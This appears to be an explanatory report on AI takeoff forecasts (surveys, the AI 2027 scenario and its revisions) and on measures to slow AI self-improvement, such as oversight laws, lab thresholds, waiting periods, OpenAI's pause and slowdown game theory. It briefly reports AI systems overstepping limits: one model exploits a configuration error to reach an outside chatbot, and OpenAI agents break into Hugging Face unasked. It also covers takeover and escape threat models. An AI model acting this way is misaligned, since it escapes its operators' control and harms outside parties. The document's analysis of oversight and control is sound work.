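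Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and that the wording strongly affected their answers.

The survey also included a question on the intelligence explosion argument, which holds that technological progress might become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Roughly half of those asked thought the argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong. They answered before AI did much research, so the result is better evidence that researchers took the idea seriously in 2023 than that it is true.

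Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, produced with Elon University and published in 2023, dealt with control rather than speed. Pew asked experts whether, by 2035, smart machines would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only these respondents, who answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

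Some of the written answers are more useful than the percentages. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future thought the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they are in control. They would choose freely, but only among the options a system offered, as at level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. He thought the loss of control could be small if people could still choose something the system had not offered. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault did not expect anyone to automate life-and-death medical decisions completely. Marcus Foth welcomed the prospect of the people now in charge losing control of decisions, given how many problems the world has.

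### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, came out on 3 April 2025. It describes the following few years in detail, with numbers that readers could later check. Eli Lifland, who wrote it with former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

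In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027, then speeds up the research that produces better AI, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, "race", AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, "slowdown", developers get the AI to do what they want, but most people still lose influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, says that power would then by default fall to a double-digit number of technology owners and members of the American executive branch.

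AI 2027 used the year its authors thought most likely, which many readers mistook for the date they expected. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. The median is 2030, the year by which the event is about as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was working on the scenario, and his co-authors' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

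The authors then changed their dates several times:

- In December 2025 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario, moved the full automation of coding back by about three to five years. One reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.
- In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new model put superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo's own prediction was "around 2030".
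- In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.
- In November 2026 the whole group said that this would probably happen in 2027.

These dates refer to different milestones, so the shifts between them are only roughly comparable. But the group moved its forecasts both earlier and later, which is some evidence that it was following the data rather than defending a date.

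In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the two authors compared the scenario's first year with events. Some of the predictions were:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
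| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Largely correct |

The best score on the software test was 72% when they wrote, so they had predicted a rise of 13 points, and the actual rise was 2.5. They estimated that the measurable predictions overall were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. They had grouped related predictions before averaging, and counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% in February. They also found that task horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

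The scenario's year of rapid takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the computing power for training and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so they moved the 65% range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

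Many of the scenario's predictions for its first year were roughly right, though too early, so Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI forecasts, was unfair to that part when he called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". But those predictions covered ordinary things such as test scores and revenue, which a forecaster could get right just by extending existing trends. Their success is weak evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which an AI takes over research and then escapes control.

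### Who changed their minds in November 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario's schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. In August, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%.

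The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this it means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Its members also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached their date for the AI researcher in several ways:

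- Extending the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line, as it affects "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the old model in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

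The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of these methods rely on data from one company over about a year. The February date is the weakest. The model behind it had given less than a 4% chance to something that then happened. Lifland and colleagues kept the few runs that got it right, but the miss could also mean that the model itself is wrong, and they could not firmly say why it had failed. In the typical run they kept, AI had research taste equal to a median researcher's by September 2026. Anthropic's test in the spring does not suggest that AI was that good, since the judge seldom preferred Claude's suggestion when the researcher had chosen well. Later models may have closed some of the gap.

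According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected much less progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that AI was progressing somewhat, but not much, faster than before, although task horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This agrees with Redwood's April estimate that AI had made researchers 1.55 times as fast, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2 under its model. METR's figures imply a factor of 1.7, well above Greenblatt's range.

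In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) judged that the evidence strongly favours an earlier date for fully automated AI research but only moderately favours an intelligence explosion afterwards, two conclusions that others had combined. An earlier version of the post divided the feedback loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thought the first link was much stronger than he had believed, but changed his mind only slightly about the second. If progress has doubled in speed without running short of chips for experiments, the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks are wrong, but a shortage could still come later. He still considered an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

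Paul Christiano, who in 2019 thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, gave the starkest warning. In the lectures published as Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he predicted much faster progress within a year or two and said that AI systems might overthrow a government as early as 2027. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This estimate is not directly comparable with his 2019 view, because it assumes less care than he hopes people will take. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself, and his call to slow down goes against OpenAI's short-term commercial interest.

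Others hardly changed their forecasts. thezvi had already expected fast progress and thought many people were overreacting to METR's report. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam became no more inclined to expect an early singularity. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from records of real work inside companies, which is messier than the tasks in METR's tests. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could finish at 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

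Naam and METR could both be right, since METR's main finding concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam relies mostly on data from OpenAI and Google. If AI keeps improving slowly at messy work, it can still speed up research for some time as an assistant without replacing the researchers. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work too, so Naam's data are stronger evidence against the 2027 forecast than against METR's measurement of the past year.

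The forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked, but one year will not settle who was right. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy, and one gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 while the other gives 20%. If none arrives, the second deserves twice as much trust as the first, having given that outcome 80% rather than 40%. If one does arrive, the first deserves three times as much trust as the second. In *AI #194*, thezvi makes a similar point, warning that some people will treat a quiet 2027 as a complete refutation. The AI Futures Project's prediction also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if companies did slow down, a quiet year would count for much less against it.

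News headlines tend to omit these qualifications. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article, reports in its headline that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A reader could easily mistake the earliest date that experts consider possible for the date they expect.

### Has it already begun?

Altman, Hassabis and Clark have all suggested that the singularity has begun or is close, but they mean different things by it. Altman said in July 2026 that it was under way, by which he meant gradual acceleration. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028, so the main step is still more than a year away on his own company's schedule.

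Hassabis's "foothills" remark puts the singularity itself in the future, which is closer to how Good and Vinge used the idea. When Clark claimed in October that it had begun, he was talking about accelerating change. According to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, Clark moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 that same month. So he too thinks the singularity can begin before AI builds its successors alone.

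Google's leaders have made narrower claims. According to the same post, its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He said researchers were working with models to develop the next ones, so people were still involved. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected this to increase over the next year.

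All these speakers lead companies that sell AI, and so does Musk, who agreed with Altman. Investors who believe a singularity is under way have more reason to pay for data centres that will not make a profit for years. Clark's interest is less simple, because a warning can make Anthropic look responsible but can also bring regulation that costs it money. These interests are a good reason to look for outside evidence. METR's assessment provides some for a large speedup at one company, though Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Nobody outside Google has published a comparable check of Brin's and Pichai's claims.

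People can still steer this progress and, to a limited extent, foresee it. The AI Futures Project was badly surprised by the speedup at Anthropic, which shows that foresight is already poor. But METR could measure what had happened within about three months, and human researchers still directed the work.

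## Ways to slow, stop or reverse the handover

People still direct most AI research, so they can still stop reliance on machines from leading to a singularity. Laws can require a person to be involved in everyday decisions, and companies or governments can limit how laboratories use AI to build AI. Rivals can agree to slow down, which would ease the competition that drives both kinds of handover. So far, most of these measures are drafts, promises or laws that do not yet apply.

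### Rules that reserve decisions for people

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, which include deciding who gets a loan or a job. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule their results and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must put people with enough training and authority in charge, and under the Act those people should be aware of the danger of automation bias.

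These duties were due to apply to lending and hiring in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in July. A bank that dismisses its loan officers during the 16-month delay will find it harder to supply the competent overseers the Act requires.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could probably comply at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where the software acts and then informs someone, as long as that person can step in. AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a laboratory could hand all its research to agents without breaking this rule.

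Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for how its AI models behave. The models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and customers cannot override this rule, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model should fail a task it can finish only by violating the code.

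Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its AI code of conduct, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee, and that it would give up some capability to keep people in control. Customers may be less willing to do so if a rival sells a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Even if every model accepted shutdown, a hospital that could not treat patients without one would be very reluctant to shut it down.

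### Why a signature can become a formality

A stricter law could require a person to sign every decision, but making her think about each one is much harder. Suppose software prepares 400 loan decisions a day for one officer. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do 24 and has to sign the other 376 on trust, and the bank can still truthfully report that a person approved every loan.

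Her incentives also favour signing. If she overrules the software and is wrong, the mistake is clearly hers, whereas if she approves a bad recommendation, she has done what her colleagues do every day. Her manager can count the files she closes but not the errors she would have caught with more time.

AI companies face the same pressure. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. A company can clear such a bottleneck by hiring more reviewers or by letting its current reviewers read less carefully, which adds no expense at first.

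An officer who has signed 10,000 recommendations and rejected none may have excellent software, or she may have stopped checking. The bank can find out by slipping known errors into her queue and counting how many she catches. Airports test security staff similarly by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag. The test also gives the officer practice, which would help with the fading skills that worried Bainbridge. An officer with 72 seconds per file would fail the test, so a law that set a minimum catch rate would force the bank to employ more officers. That would make the law more effective than a signature rule, but also more expensive.

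### Thresholds for automated research

Inside the laboratories, the main limits are those companies set for themselves. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the speed of the company's research. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point, but METR was less sure.

In November METR added that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Utah news site KSL. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

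METR's figures do not settle the question either. The 1.7-fold speedup implied by its central estimates is below the threshold, but METR thought total progress might have sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.06 times the old rate at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end. AI's contribution would then be a factor of between 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06) and 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). The threshold lies inside that range, so Anthropic could defend either answer.

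Even clearly crossing the threshold might not slow the research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, crossing the threshold would be a reason for closer scrutiny but would not oblige Anthropic to stop. A prompt announcement from Anthropic would still be a useful warning to governments and rivals.

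OpenAI's threshold is open to a similar objection. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but that it gives no test for recognising one. The paper adds that OpenAI brought in outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. A company that would lose money by crossing a threshold should not be the only judge of whether it has done so.

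### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits, including a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to build its successor. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make the next one more capable.

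The wait delays research by less than its full length, because the laboratory can keep using the old model. Suppose research goes 1.7 times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. During a 90-day wait, the laboratory does as much research as it would in 153 days without AI, instead of 180. Once it has the new model, it can make up the missing 27 days' worth in two weeks. By the same calculation, the 14-day trial sets Anthropic back about two days.

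If the new model would instead make research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set the laboratory back about 75 days. A fixed waiting period therefore slows research most when a new model is far better than the last, which is when people most need time to study it.

A developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to trigger the wait. The regulator would need a reliable measure of capability to prevent this. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss and misses the same gains from later training. Its chief scientist also admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures either.

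Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that fails safety tests. This would be a real change from company policies, which companies can rewrite themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that the tests and risk reports would have much force. He points out that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another for its own use.

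### OpenAI's 11-day pause

OpenAI has shown that a leading laboratory can pause training. On 20 September 2026 it paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot over the internet. It had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Also in September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

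OpenAI paused training and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company used the pause to find and fix weaknesses, and restarted training on 1 October. After restarting, it kept training runs off the internet.

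OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided when it had met it, but the automatic rule at the Chicago exchange had fixed the length of its pause in advance. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review, and OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs by late October. During the pause, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety before continuing such training. If outsiders examined those documents, the decision to restart would no longer depend only on the company's confidence.

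The pause also lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI's customers could keep using the models it had already released. OpenAI says it still lost ground to competitors by stopping, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A year-long pause would make both problems much more serious. And this pause followed an obvious incident, but a gradual loss of human influence might never produce one.

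### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that if only one company stopped, the main effect would be to change who was in front. A joint pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

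Anthropic compared this with arms control and thought AI would be harder to police. A company can hide a training run much more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and the chips used for training have many other uses. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can verify an agreement, but such arrangements took decades to develop.

On 12 September Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the industry should already be slowing down, though not stopping. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. His plan has three parts:

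- Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They may need the government to exempt them from competition law.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis supported him too. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) also mentions a petition for deliberate pacing that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed. After the June proposal, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said Musk "would never slow down". Musk's approval in September is only weak evidence against that, since agreeing required nothing of him.

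President Donald Trump rejected the proposal to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The plan gives some basis for this suspicion. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, and would keep advanced chips from China to protect that lead.

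Other critics share Amodei's worry but not his remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would not depend on the companies' goodwill, but an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

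The White House has nevertheless moved some way towards the plan. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the pace of progress, though both could help each side learn what the other is doing.

### Two laboratories and an inspector

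Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many of his former colleagues feel their companies are "trapped in a race", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A table with invented values shows how the trap works. Each cell gives two numbers, which show how good the outcome is for laboratory A and then for laboratory B.

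| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (10 instead of 8, or 4 instead of 2), and the same is true of B. They both race and get 4 each, although they would have had 8 each if neither had raced. The two banks were in the same position, but a laboratory can race in secret, whereas each bank could easily tell that the other had dropped its checks because the other's customers were getting answers within a minute.

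Now suppose the laboratories agree to slow down and let inspectors in. If the inspectors catch a cheat early enough, the other laboratory starts racing too, and both get 4. With a probability d of being caught, a laboratory that cheats can expect

10 × (1 − d) + 4 × d = 10 − 6d.

Keeping the agreement is worth 8, so a laboratory gains by cheating only if d, the chance of being caught, is below one third. Inspectors can miss most cheating and the agreement will still hold. If winning the race in secret were worth 100 instead of 10, they would have to catch about 96% of cheating. Verification therefore has to be much better if laboratories believe that the winner will take everything.

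The laboratories may also fear that racing would end badly even for the winner. If racing alone is worth only 6 to A, because its own system might escape its control, A prefers to slow down as long as B does. A then needs inspectors mainly to confirm that B is slowing down. Anthropic's statement in June fits these values, while Trump's remark fits a large prize for winning. Much of the disagreement about whether a slowdown is possible therefore depends on how dangerous people think winning would be.

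Inspection cannot help if one side dislikes the agreement itself. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth only 3 to B, the follower, because it may leave B permanently behind. B then prefers a race, which is worth 4, even if it trusts A completely. China could see Amodei's plan this way. To get the follower to sign, the leader would have to offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits or access to chips, but Amodei's plan keeps the chip restrictions in place.

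The first inspectors are now at work. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

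These evaluators mostly study whether OpenAI's models behave well and whether its safeguards work. A rival that had agreed to slow down would also need to know, within weeks, how fast OpenAI was progressing. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can detect a large acceleration. But the work took about 11 weeks, even with unusually good access, and the margin of error was so wide that METR could easily have missed a speedup of only 20%.

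### What a delay would cost

The most serious objection to slowing down is that people will die waiting for what AI could provide. In a recent book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that everyone will die if anyone builds AI more capable than people. Bostrom replied that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it, since people now alive will otherwise die within decades. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes this objection seriously.

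A rough calculation helps compare the two dangers. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This counts only people alive today and treats every death alike. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks the danger is negligible should oppose even a short delay, and anyone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk by several percentage points should accept a long one.

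A slowdown delays cures less if it covers only the use of AI to build better AI, because doctors and chemists can keep using existing models. But a slowdown could also increase the danger, for instance if careful laboratories slowed down and a careless one took the lead.

A delay also reduces the risk only if researchers use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.
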